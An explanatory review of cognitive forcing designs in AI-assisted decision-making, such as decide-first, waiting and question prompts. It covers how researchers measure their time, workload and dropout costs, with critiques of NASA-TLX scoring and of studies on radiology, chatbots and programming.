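# Workload and time costs of cognitive forcing in AI-assisted tasks

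## What is cognitive forcing, and what can it cost?

Cognitive forcing means building a step into a computer interface that makes people think before they accept an AI system's answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on one such step with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and judged which of 33 possible findings each image contained. An AI tool had scored every finding and flagged the likely ones. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags as soon as they opened an image. The other eight had to enter their own diagnoses before they could click a button to reveal the AI's results, and could then change their answers.

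The researchers expected the extra step to slow people down but found no sign that it did. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though the groups were small enough that a difference of a minute could have gone unnoticed. The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong.

### Relying on AI too much or too little

These radiologists were making AI-assisted decisions, in which an AI system offers an answer and a person makes the final decision. Such decisions can fail through overreliance, which is accepting AI output that is wrong, or underreliance, which is rejecting AI output that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this distinction to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called the two failures misuse and disuse of automation. Neither is a measure of trust, since a person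 can distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

These failures are harder to count than to define. Suppose a radiologist's own reading is wrong, the AI makes the same mistake, and the final diagnosis is therefore wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 papers, shows that researchers classify this case differently. The older convention counts it as overreliance because the person agreed with a wrong AI. A newer one, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, excludes it because the advice changed nothing. The newer convention requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. When the interface gives immediate advice (the AI's suggestion appears with the task), researchers don't have that record. They therefore have to use the older convention to compare immediate advice with a design like the one above, and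 some of what they count as overreliance will be ordinary human error.

A cognitive forcing design is an interface step that makes the user think at the moment of decision, before accepting AI output. A training course on AI errors doesn't count because it happens at another time, and a confidence score doesn't count because the user can ignore it. For some years, the standard remedy for overreliance was to attach an explanation to each AI suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argued in *To Trust or to Think* that this disappoints because checking an explanation takes effort, and people would rather form a general view of how good the AI is and go by that. They proposed cognitive forcing to make some of that effort hard to avoid.

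### The main forms

The eight radiologists used a decide-first design, in which the user gives an answer, then sees the AI's suggestion and may revise. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, uses the term "second reader" for an AI used this way, after the radiologist has read the scan, and "concurrent reader" for one whose results are visible during the reading.

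A waiting design delays the suggestion for a set time. In Buçinca and colleagues' version, people saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image. The researchers hoped people would form their own guess while they waited, but didn't require it. An on-request design shows the suggestion only when people click a button, on the theory that people who ask for advice will engage with it. The same team considered this a light form of forcing.

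Generative AI has brought forms of cognitive forcing suited to long text or code. One is to make the user answer a question about the output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked people short questions about an AI's plan for a piece of writing before they decided whether to accept the draft. Some questions were about the assumptions behind the plan, and others were about what would happen if a key step changed. Another form is limited or partial output, which leaves the user to supply the rest of the answer. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built one chatbot that gave a single sentence per turn and another that replied only with questions.

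It is not obvious what all of these have in common. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) described the common feature as withholding the system's recommendation, perhaps while offering explanatory information, so that the user has to weigh the options. That description fits waiting and deciding first, but it fits the question form less well because the user can already read the AI's plan. A broader description is that the user has to do something, or at least sit through something, before accepting the AI's advice. Only an experiment can show whether the user thinks during that step.

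The name comes from design and the practice largely from medicine. *Chapter 3. How To Mistake-Proof the Design*, a US health agency's guide, credits Donald Norman, who writes on the psychology of everyday objects, with recommending "forcing functions", constraints that block the next stage of a task when one stage fails. Croskerry (2003), in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*, proposed that emergency doctors learn to monitor their own reasoning and apply similar checks to it. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, described forcing functions ranging from absolute constraints, such as taking concentrated potassium off hospital wards, to gentle encouragement. Their wider list of remedies for biased thinking includes early versions of the AI designs. Some emergency physicians assess the patient before reading the nurse's notes (deciding first),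 and some surgical teams plan a time-out (waiting). The record in medicine is mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites one study in which training in these strategies did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors on computer-based cases. The time and effort required also depend on who applies the strategy. Doctors apply it to themselves and can skip it when a case is plain, whereas an interface typically imposes the step every time, including on the many cases where the AI is right and the user would have agreed anyway.

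### Four kinds of cost

The most visible cost is time per task, best measured by completion time, which runs from the start of a task to the final answer and includes any imposed wait. Adding up the parts of the design instead can misstate this total. A 30-second wait may add less than 30 seconds if people use it to work out an answer they would otherwise work out afterwards. A decide-first design may mostly move thinking from after the advice to before it, which may explain the radiologists' times. Completion time does not measure opportunity cost, which is what people could have achieved elsewhere in the added minutes.

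The effort users feel can vary independently of the time a task takes. Sitting through a wait takes time but very little effort. One of Chen and Gero's chatbots blurred its response unless the user held down four keys near the corners of the keyboard, which occupied both hands even if the user needed only a moment to read. Deciding first has a subtler burden. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025) point out in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that the user's analysis and the AI's remain separate, so the user has to make sense of the AI's answer afterward while anchored in their own prediction. Timing a task doesn't measure felt effort, so researchers have to ask users about it, usually with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that rates workload on six scales) or a few questions drawn from it.

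Unlike the other drawbacks of cognitive forcing, added effort is partly intended. These designs exist to make people think, so a rise in mental demand may mean that they work. Chen and Gero counted friction as productive when it directed attention to the task, the user's own reasoning or the AI's output, but not when it merely made the interaction harder. A single workload score does not separate the two, because frustration with a timer and hard thought about an argument can both raise it.

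Some people will quit or avoid the tool, a drawback that is easy to miss because averages of time and effort include only the people who stayed. If a forcing design drives away impatient people, the remaining users may look calm and diligent even if the design did not make them so. Researchers therefore need to count how many people leave under each condition and check for differential dropout, which means that more people leave under one condition than another.

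Even that count leaves out less visible kinds of avoidance. All 24 of Chen and Gero's participants finished their session and received a $30 gift card. Yet one of them, using a chatbot that hid its response again every 15 seconds, recalled "I just wrote it myself." Another met a minimum prompt length by typing strings of repeated letters. Both count as completers, though one had partly stopped using the AI and the other had got around the forcing. A paid session of about an hour is a poor test of whether people would give up on a tool. Fogliato and colleagues also asked whether the radiologists would use a similar AI in their daily jobs, which is more relevant but measures intention rather than actual use.

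Finally, cognitive forcing can delay good advice or lead users to reject it. Delay matters most in urgent work, where a correct suggestion loses value while the user waits. When the AI gives suggestions only on request, the user may never see them because they never ask. Forcing also aims to make people more willing to reject the AI's suggestions, but they may reject correct ones too, which is known as underreliance.

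In the radiology experiment, on findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who decided first were 66% accurate when the AI was wrong, against 62% for those who saw its advice immediately. When the AI was right, those who decided first were 94% accurate, against 96% for those with immediate advice. These gaps are small relative to the uncertainty in a sample of 19, so they illustrate a possible trade-off but don't establish its size. If they were real, the two-point loss on right advice would far outweigh the four-point gain on wrong advice, because the AI was correct on 94% of all findings. Overall accuracy combines the two effects. To distinguish them, researchers have to know which suggestions were right and score the two groups of cases separately.

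Few experiments measure all four costs. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues brought cognitive forcing into the study of AI advice. Its listed measures included ratings of difficulty and of willingness to use the system, but not completion time. A claim that a design is "costly" or "cheap" may rest on one of the four costs when the other three are unknown.

### Slower than what?

Whether cognitive forcing appears to increase or reduce time and workload can depend on the condition it is compared with. In a hypothetical example, a scan takes 100 seconds to read without AI, 60 seconds with immediate advice and 80 seconds with a forcing design. The forcing design takes a third longer than immediate advice but a fifth less time than unaided work. If it took 120 seconds, it would be slower than both. People choosing between interfaces mainly need the comparison with immediate advice, because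 it isolates what the forcing step adds. The comparison with unaided work is needed to decide whether to adopt the tool at all.

A decide-first design should take longer than unaided work, because the user does the whole task and then also reads the advice. It can be faster only if people rush their first answer because they know they can revise it. Waiting, on-request and partial-output designs don't require users to complete the task before seeing advice, so they could be faster or slower than unaided work.

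*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies that compared AI-assisted with unaided reading of lung CT scans. When radiologists decided before seeing the AI's output (the AI as second reader), a case took about 78 seconds longer than unaided reading. When they saw the output while reading (the AI as concurrent reader), it took about 11 seconds less. Both differences are in the expected direction, but neither was statistically significant, and the plausible range for the concurrent reader ran from roughly eight minutes faster to eight minutes slower. This is weak evidence about time, but a good reason to ask which baseline a quoted figure uses.

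Chen and Gero asked people to write 50 to 80 words and included both baselines, an ordinary chatbot and writing alone. People took longer on average with each of the six designs than with either baseline. An AI can save little time on a paragraph that short, so the result may not carry over to longer documents. Fogliato and colleagues did not test radiologists working without the AI, so their data cannot show whether the AI saved either group time.

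The two conditions should also differ only in the forcing step, which can be hard to arrange. One of Chen and Gero's chatbots required prompts of at least 20 words and capped its reply at about half the length of the prompt. If people take longer with it, the cause may be the minimum prompt length, the shorter reply, or both.

Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure in which people answer before they see the AI's advice, mostly because researchers need that first answer to measure reliance. In much of this literature, the baseline condition therefore already requires people to decide first. If researchers add another forcing step and find that it adds little time or workload, they have measured the effect of that step alone. The total increase compared with showing advice immediately could be considerably larger.

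## How do studies measure the added effort?

People usually fill in NASA-TLX, the standard questionnaire on felt effort, straight after a task. A group at NASA's Ames Research Center developed it in the 1980s for aviation research, and its use soon spread. Sandra Hart, one of its developers, surveyed 550 studies involving NASA-TLX in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (2006). Their subjects ranged from military cockpits to cell phones.

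### From six ratings to one score

NASA's manual divides the six scales into two groups. Mental demand, physical demand and temporal demand (time pressure) describe what the task imposes on the person. Effort, performance and frustration describe how the person coped with the task. Effort is how hard they had to work to reach their level of performance, and performance is how successful they think they were.

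People mark each scale on a line with 20 equal intervals, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. Most scales run from low to high, but performance runs from good to poor, so a high performance rating means the person thinks they did badly. The manual warns that this confuses some people.

To weight the ratings, researchers then show the person all 15 possible pairs of scales and ask which scale in each pair contributed more to the task's workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picks it, from zero to five. To get the overall score, researchers multiply each rating by its weight, add up the results and divide by 15. They can use one set of weights for several versions of a task if the sources of workload are similar.

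Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings to get a "raw" score. *Synthetic TLX* (2026), a paper on forecasting workload ratings with simulated users, describes this as common practice because the comparisons take time and their benefit is unclear.

Suppose a radiologist has just used a decide-first design and gives these invented answers:

| Scale | Rating | Pairs won | Rating × pairs won |
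|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 75 | 5 | 375 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 55 | 3 | 165 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Frustration | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Total | 240 | 15 | 855 |

The raw score is 240 / 6 = 40, and the weighted score is 855 / 15 = 57. The weighted score is higher because the scales that mattered most to the radiologist also had the highest ratings.

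Raw and weighted scores can differ by a similar amount in real ratings. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) gave the full NASA-TLX to seven people after a data visualization task. Their scores averaged 51.81 raw and 65.29 weighted. "NASA-TLX" scores from two papers can therefore differ by more than ten points because of the scoring method rather than the interface.

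The choice matters less within a single study, as long as every condition uses the same formula. In 29 studies that compared the two versions, Hart found the raw score sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes equally so, and concluded that researchers could apparently use either.

### What forcing studies change

Forcing studies often alter the questionnaire further. Chen and Gero left out temporal demand and averaged the other five scales. Ghosh and colleagues left out physical demand instead, averaged the remaining five, and took answers on a 5-point scale. The same ratings from the radiologist average 37 with the first set of five scales and 47 with the second.

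Leaving out the physical demand scale makes some sense for desk work. Nearly everyone rates it low, so dropping it raises the average in every condition, and comparisons within the study still hold. But the result can't be compared with six-scale scores from other studies, which is why Pahr and Di Bartolomeo object even to sensible deletions. Leaving out temporal demand is harder to defend in a study of imposed friction. Chen and Gero, for example, gave people who used their chatbot with the 15-second timer no scale for reporting that they felt rushed.

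A change in the number of answer options looks harmless because a simple formula converts the answers. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), a study of robot help with medication in dementia care, took ratings from 1 to 10, subtracted 1 from the average, divided by 9 and multiplied by 100. For 5-point answers the divisor is 4, and the five options become 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. (Multiplying by 20 instead would turn the middle option into 60.)

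The conversion can't restore the detail lost by using a 5-point scale. Someone who would have moved from 55 to 65 on the original line may tick the same box both times. Averaging over many people recovers part of this detail, but a finding of "no difference" is somewhat weaker evidence when it comes from 5-point answers than from the full line.

The most drastic change to the NASA-TLX is to replace its six ratings with a single question, as Buçinca and colleagues did when they had people rate how difficult the task was. A single question is quick, and some researchers have argued that it estimates overall workload well. But according to NASA's manual, a single overall rating varies more between people than the score built from six ratings. "Difficult" is also narrower than "effortful", because a 30-second wait can be tiresome without making anything difficult. A difficulty rating cannot be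 converted into a NASA-TLX score.

These differences make it hard for reviewers to combine results. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviews 21 studies of 2,885 professionals. It covers AI assistance in general, not forcing designs specifically. Sixteen of the studies used NASA-TLX or a measure derived from it, with three, four or six items and different score ranges.

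In one of these studies, 40 clinicians tried software that drafts clinical notes from conversations, and their workload score fell from 221.2 to 118.2, or by 46.6%. In another, a simulation, eight psychiatrists scored 461.3 without such software and 25.0 with it. Scores above 100 must be totals rather than averages, and the first study totaled three scales while the second totaled six. If every scale ran to 100, the drop per scale was about 34 points in the first study and 73 in the second, so the second drop was roughly twice as large per scale, compared with four times as large in total.

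Gong and colleagues pooled one scale at a time and expressed each difference in standard deviations, which don't depend on the scale's range. Only two studies, both of note-drafting software, were similar enough to pool. Effort fell by 1.29 standard deviations (plausible range 0.42 to 2.16) and temporal demand by 1.46 (0.11 to 2.81). Mental demand also fell by 1.29, but its plausible range included zero. The users were mostly volunteers who had adopted the software early, so they may have been keener on it than their colleagues.

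AI that marks findings or raises alerts did less well. After one children's emergency department introduced AI warnings about sepsis, workload scores rose from 43 to 57. Radiologists who read prostate scans with an AI tool reported no significant change in workload, but their reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, which a workload questionnaire alone would not have shown. The reviewers suspect that checking AI output adds its own burden. None of the 21 studies measured that burden with a validated instrument, which leaves a gap for research on forcing, because forcing designs try to increase checking.

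### Why the scales need separate readings

The raw score averages the ratings, so it can't distinguish intended thought from irritation. If a forcing design added 30 points to mental demand, compared with immediate advice, and left the other ratings unchanged, the raw score would rise by 5. It would also rise by 5 if an irritating timer added 30 points to frustration and nothing else. If a design added 20 points to mental demand and took 20 off frustration, the score would not change.

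The weighted score can worsen the problem. With the radiologist's weights, 30 more points of mental demand raise the score by 10 points, while 30 more points of frustration raise it by 2. The design that made the radiologist think would therefore appear to add five times as much workload as the one that only caused frustration.

Temporal demand, like frustration, is usually a cost, because people rarely gain anything from feeling rushed. Physical demand is also a cost in most desk work. Self-rated performance is harder to interpret, because someone who has just had to question an AI's reasoning may feel less successful while judging more accurately.

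Chen and Gero's results show what the separate scales can add to the overall score. All six of their designs raised the overall score, mental demand and effort compared with an ordinary chatbot, but the designs differed more on frustration. It rose more than three times as much with the chatbot that demanded long prompts as with one that had users write a tentative answer before it replied. Physical demand rose most with the two designs that hid the text until users worked a slider or held down keys.

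Even a separate measure of mental demand doesn't show whether people were thinking about the task or the interface. In an interview, one participant described being preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" when the text disappeared. That is also mental demand, but designers would not count it as critical thinking.

Hart regarded the separate scales as a continuing strength of the questionnaire because they help designers locate the source of a problem. Some researchers still prefer to keep the single score. The six scales tend to correlate, which Hart took as a sign that they all measure aspects of the same thing, but they can still respond differently to a particular design, as frustration did here. Testing six scales separately also makes a "significant" result more likely to occur by chance, and Pahr and Di Bartolomeo point out that the analysis then needs a statistical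 correction. Researchers can limit the number of tests by naming in advance the one or two scales they care about.

### Criticisms and replies

The weights have drawn the most technical criticism, including about what they mean. In NASA's manual, the weights apply to a specific task, and people choose one factor from each pair after at least some experience of that task. In Hart's later account, people choose at the beginning of a study, based on their personal definition of workload. The two procedures measure different things, so the same person could give different answers.

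The arithmetic also has problems. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021) showed in *Weight watchers* that comparing all 15 pairs of scales consistently always produces the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The top scale gets a third of the total weight no matter how much more it matters than the others, and the bottom scale doesn't count at all. Two scales can get equal weights only if the person's answers are inconsistent. Virtanen and colleagues proposed simpler methods, such as giving the most important scale 100 points and the others the same or fewer. They accept the raw average only where researchers already know that the scales matter about equally.

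Pahr and Di Bartolomeo defend the original weighted procedure because the weights show what people found burdensome, which the ratings alone don't. In their small online study, the weighted version took a median of 156 seconds, compared with 81 for the raw version, and people found it more frustrating (a median of 70 against 40). Only 20 people finished, 17 of them in those two groups, so the figures are rough. A forcing study has little reason to use the weighted version, because its readers need to know which scales changed, and the ratings are enough to show that.

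People rate a task relative to what they expected or have just done. Hart acknowledged that a very different preceding task can shift the ratings, and that people use more or less of the scale depending on the range of experiences they are given. The recommended remedies are to give everyone reference experiences or instructions beforehand and to control the order of tasks.

Ratings of effort may depend on whether each participant tries one design or several. Chen and Gero's participants each used all eight interfaces, with the order balanced across people so that no design always came last. But everyone also used an ordinary chatbot in the same session, which may have made the friction feel worse. In Ghosh and colleagues' online experiment, each person saw only one design. People with nothing to compare it with may treat the forcing step as normal, so their ratings may understate the added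 effort. A study that used both arrangements could show how much the comparison affects ratings.

For the same reason, a score means little on its own. Hart thought the field was far from finding a "redline" above which workload is too high across different tasks, and suggested that a pooled analysis of the many existing studies might help to find one. Some authors still sort scores into fixed bands. *Prompt-with-Me* (2025), which tested a tool for managing AI prompts inside a programming environment, put its overall mean of 21 in a "medium" band that ran from 10 to 29, but then described the load as light. A difference between two conditions in the same study is much easier to defend than a label for a single score.

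The questionnaire also doesn't separate the task from the interface, so if people find an essay hard to judge and the forcing questions awkward, both affect the same rating. A comparison condition with the same task largely solves this, since the task's contribution should be similar in both groups. *Advancing NASA-TLX* (2024) offers a more direct solution for virtual and augmented reality, in which people rate the task on the usual scales and the technology on additional ones, such as ease of use and visual comfort. A forcing study could also ask about the forcing step separately, although people in a condition without forcing would have nothing to rate.

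Kosch and colleagues, whose critique Pahr and Di Bartolomeo discuss, valued NASA-TLX's simplicity but objected that it was not designed for human-computer interaction research and that a single total can hide what contributes to it. Its original testing was also incomplete by today's standards. A checklist in HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a university catalogue of questionnaires, lists a test of validity in the original source but no test of reliability or of how the six scales group together. Hart answered such doubts by pointing out that the questionnaire had repeatedly detected differences that experimenters had created. This is good evidence that it detects workload, but weaker evidence that any particular scale measures what its name suggests.

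### Measuring effort without asking

All these ratings depend on what people notice and remember. Other methods record signs of effort during the task. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. As mental demand grows, slow theta activity toward the front of the head tends to increase and alpha activity further back tends to fall.

In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) recorded EEG from 34 people as they identified objects in noisy images. Each person had six seconds to answer alone, then saw the AI's answer and decided again. The researchers took the EEG signal as a sign of how hard each person found each decision. People relied on the AI appropriately when their workload was low and tended to over-rely on it when their workload was high.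 Because everyone decided first and had the same fixed time, the experiment can't show how much effort or time deciding first adds, but it shows that researchers can record workload in such a task without interrupting people with a questionnaire.

Studies can also measure pupil size, since pupils widen with mental effort. But pupils also react to light, which makes the results harder to interpret when the interface being tested blurs or covers part of the screen. Eye trackers and EEG equipment tend to be expensive and need careful calibration.

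A cheaper method is to give people a second, trivial task. The more attention the main task takes, the slower they should be at the second one. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to programming. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and participants pressed a button on their thumb as soon as they felt it.

The participants were computer science students at Colorado State University. Twenty-two finished, but the researchers excluded one for technical problems and another for never using the AI when it was available. The remaining 20 each read six pieces of Java code, two each of about 30, 45 and 70 lines. For one piece of each length they could consult Google's Gemini chatbot on a second monitor, and for the other they worked alone. After a few minutes they lost access to the chatbot and answered four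 multiple-choice questions with the code still in view. They then completed the NASA-TLX, which the researchers scored without weights, and answered one question about how easy the task had been.

Reactions were 11.2% slower overall in the AI condition. The gap was 12.7% while people read the code and 6.9% during the quiz, when nobody had the AI. The researchers excluded periods when people typed prompts, because typing interferes with pressing a button; including them would have raised the overall figure to 13.5%. Reactions were slower with AI at all three code lengths, and the researchers found no sign that Java experience made a difference. Quiz scores were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without. Both were close to the maximum, which left little room for the AI to help.

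Neither questionnaire showed a significant difference (p = .180 for NASA-TLX and .161 for the ease question). White and colleagues conclude that the students failed to notice how much effort the AI required. But the analysis used 8,048 reactions and at most 120 sets of questionnaire answers, so the questionnaires were less likely to detect a small change. People also gave their ratings only once, after the quiz, so the ratings may reflect the quiz as much as the reading. A non-significant result from 20 people doesn't show that the two conditions felt the same, let alone that AI felt easier, as the paper's title suggests.

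The carry-over into the quiz is the more interesting result, because participants no longer had the chatbot, so the work of handling it can't explain their slow reactions. White and colleagues suggest that the AI's explanations had cut short the reasoning readers use to build their own understanding of code, so the questions took more work to answer. About a quarter of participants described letting the AI's explanation replace direct reading of the code, which fits this account. But tiredness from the busier reading phase could produce the same pattern, and the high quiz scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

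This experiment compared AI assistance with no assistance and had no forcing condition, so its 11.2% is not an estimate of what forcing adds. A further study could test whether a decide-first design reduces the carry-over. It should if the carry-over comes from a weak grasp of the code, since people would have to work the code out before they saw an explanation. Forcing might then raise effort during the reading and lower it afterwards, and a questionnaire at the end would not separate the two effects.

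The button method would need care in a forcing study. If a chatbot makes people hold down keys with both hands, they have no thumb free to press the button. Average reaction time also reflects effort at a given moment, not total effort over a task. People have little to do during a 30-second wait and should react quickly, so a waiting design could lower the average while lengthening the task.

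## How are time and dropout measured, and what do the figures miss?

Researchers can record completion time without asking participants anything, but the result depends on when they start and stop the clock. If they start it when the AI's advice appears instead of when the task appears, they leave out any 30-second wait or required first answer that comes before the advice, and the forcing design seems to add almost no time. If they stop it after the final answer, they may include the time people spend rating their workload, which is part of the study and not the forcing design.

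A total shows how much longer a design takes but not where the time goes. To find that out, researchers need a time stamp for each step:

| Stage | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed wait | The task appears | The interface releases the advice |
| First judgment | The task appears | The user submits a first answer |
| Reading the advice | The advice appears | The user starts to change the answer, or confirms it |
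| Revising | The user starts to change the answer | The user submits the final answer |

Few designs have all four stages. A waiting design has no first answer to record, so any judgment people make during the wait goes unrecorded. When advice appears immediately, people read it together with the task, and time stamps can't separate the two. Researchers can therefore compare total times across all designs, but they can compare stage times only between designs that share a stage. Even in a decide-first design, time stamps separate reading from revising only roughly. Someone who confirms an answer after ten seconds may have spent most of that time reconsidering it or looking for the button.

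In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave the stages separate timers. Their participants solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. In the decide-first design with time pressure, participants had a 60-second countdown for the first answer and a 20-second countdown for the revision, but they could overrun both. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which time pressure could raise or lower reliance on the AI, depending on the type of task and the stage at which the pressure came.

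Some studies fix the length of the session instead of the number of tasks. In their second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues gave people 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as possible. A slow design can't lengthen such a session, so people finish fewer tasks instead. Because fast workers complete more tasks than slow ones, the researchers averaged the results across participants rather than across tasks to keep the fast workers from dominating.

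### Skewed times and practice

Completion times have a lower limit but no upper limit, so a few very long ones can raise the mean. Suppose five people take 40, 50, 60, 70 and 380 seconds. The mean is 120 seconds, which is longer than four of the five took. The median is 60 seconds, and it would stay the same if the slowest person had taken an hour.

A log transform falls between the two. Researchers average the logarithms of the times and convert the result back to seconds, which gives about 80 here. Differences between conditions then become ratios, such as "20% longer". Ratios suit added time that grows with the task, such as extra thought about hard cases, better than they suit a fixed wait, because 30 seconds is 75% of a 40-second task but only 8% of a 380-second one. Chen and Gero instead used rank-based tests, which limit the influence of extreme times. These tests can show that one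 interface tends to take longer than another, but researchers need the times themselves to estimate how much longer.

The mean is still useful, even though it is sensitive to outliers. An employer pays for the time spent on slow cases too, and the total time is the mean multiplied by the number of tasks. Mean times for each stage also add up to the mean total, whereas medians generally don't. If a study reports both the mean and the median, readers can use the one that fits their question.

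Researchers often remove extreme values before analysis. In their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues started with 207 people and removed 44 who failed the practice questions. They then removed four more, who had either answered at least three questions in under three seconds each or taken much longer on one question than on the rest. In a forcing study, this second rule could hide part of the burden that forcing adds, because the forcing step may have made someone's attention wander, though the rule is reasonable for a puzzle study. Readers need to know how many people the researchers removed from each condition.

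Practice is another source of error, because people get faster as they go. If everyone used immediate advice first and the forcing design second, practice would hide some of the added time. Researchers can rotate the order, as Chen and Gero did, but one condition can still change how people behave in the next. Swaroop and colleagues found this when they alternated five-minute blocks with and without a timer. People who had worked under the timer stayed fast after it disappeared, so their later untimed blocks didn't show how they would have worked if they had never had one. The researchers then ran a second experiment in which each of 316 people had a timer either throughout or not at all.

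Forcing could carry over in the same way. Someone who has just had to answer first may keep doing so when the AI's answer is already on the screen, which would make the two designs look more alike than they are. Giving each design to a separate group avoids this, but it takes more participants because people differ so much in speed. Neither arrangement shows what happens over months of use, when the added time might shrink as people get used to the step or learn to get around it.

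### Waiting and thinking

Two people could have identical completion times even if one spent a 30-second wait working out an answer, as the designer intended, and the other spent it reading the news.

*Now Check Your Input* (Gould, Cox and colleagues, 2016) examines such pauses in data entry without AI. It describes a device that British railways adopted after a 1935 crash, which made signalmen wind a handle for a couple of minutes before a dangerous maneuver. Signalmen were supposed to use that time to think again, but they could read a newspaper instead.

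In a lab experiment by Gould and colleagues, 33 people copied six-digit numbers, with either no lockout or a lockout of three or six seconds before they could confirm a number. The software secretly altered some entries to create errors, and people with longer lockouts caught more of them. In a second experiment, on a crowdsourcing platform, longer lockouts led workers to switch to other activities, which made the lockouts less effective. The researchers had argued beforehand that people check during a lockout because they have little else to do. Switching tasks takes some effort, so it isn't worthwhile for a very short pause, but it becomes more attractive as the pause grows.

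The 30-second wait that Buçinca and colleagues tested was five times as long as the longest of these lab lockouts, and their participants were online crowdworkers, so some of them quite possibly did something else while the AI was "processing". *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a paper on short waits for AI agents, cites a common design guideline that users start to lose attention after about ten seconds. It also cites research in which people spent roughly 60% of their everyday waiting time on leisure, and other work suggesting that short breaks can help people sustain attention. An idle wait may therefore have some value even if it doesn't improve the decision at hand.

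AI tools that work for minutes at a time widen the gap between how long a task takes and how long a person spends on it. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, asked software developers to record how long their tasks took. Some found this difficult because they did unrelated work while an AI agent was running. A task could take ten minutes from start to finish but need only three minutes of the developer's attention.

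It helps to report the wait a forcing design imposes separately from the time when the user could act. A browser can record when the study window loses focus, which shows when people open another tab. It can't detect someone looking at a phone, and someone who isn't typing or moving the mouse may be thinking hard. Time with the window active is therefore only an upper limit on thinking time.

### Why people's own estimates won't do

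People can be poor judges of delay, so asking them whether a forcing step slowed them down is easier than timing them but may be less reliable. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI assistant replied after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. When asked, 26.6% of participants said they had noticed a delay after 2-second waits, 66.3% after 9-second waits and 81.5% after 20-second waits. Nearly a fifth of those who waited 20 seconds each time did not report a delay, including one who had assumed that the AI needed the time because it was providing a lot of information.

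People can also misjudge whether AI speeds up or slows down their work. In an earlier METR trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them faster.

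The 19% figure describes AI tools from early 2025 and is out of date. When METR repeated the study with later tools, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. METR considers the newer data unreliable because of who took part. The original trial's lesson about self-estimates doesn't depend on how good the tools were.

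In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (May 2026), Yu, Cheng and colleagues looked for the same error in much shorter tasks. They used 24 tasks that take less than five minutes, such as naming an Olympic medalist or summarizing an article. A sample of 401 people predicted how long the tasks would take, and a sample of 836 did them, either alone or with a GPT-4o chatbot on the page. All were US adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research. A hidden timer recorded completion times, and people rated each task on five of the six NASA-TLX scales, leaving out physical demand.

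People expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds per task on average, but the average time with AI was not significantly different from the average time without it. Predictions for unaided work were accurate to within three seconds, but tasks with AI took about 58 seconds longer than predicted. AI did save about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. For a logic puzzle, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but it added nearly two. They spent much of that time trying to understand a long-winded answer.

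Yu and colleagues also split the time spent with AI into writing the prompt, waiting for the model and dealing with the response. The wait averaged only 2.89 seconds, so users spent nearly all the time on the other two steps. A forcing study that measured only the chatbot's response time would miss most of this time.

The workload results differed from the time results. Workload ratings were 0.61 points lower with AI on a 7-point scale, equivalent to about 10 points out of 100. Workload and completion time were weakly correlated (0.26). Yu and colleagues suggest that people expect AI to save time because they confuse saving time with saving effort.

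That is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly. The "perceived" times were forecasts, mostly by people who never did the tasks, and nobody estimated afterwards how long a task had taken. The results don't show that work with AI feels shorter than it is, although the paper's conclusion describes the illusion in those terms. The researchers also excluded wrong and careless answers (6.3% of answers from people working alone and 4.0% from people using AI), so the times cover only acceptable work.

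None of these experiments included a forcing design. But if people judge time by effort, they may overestimate the delay from a demanding question and underestimate the delay from an easy wait. Answers to "How much did this slow you down?" would then partly measure the same thing as the workload questionnaire.

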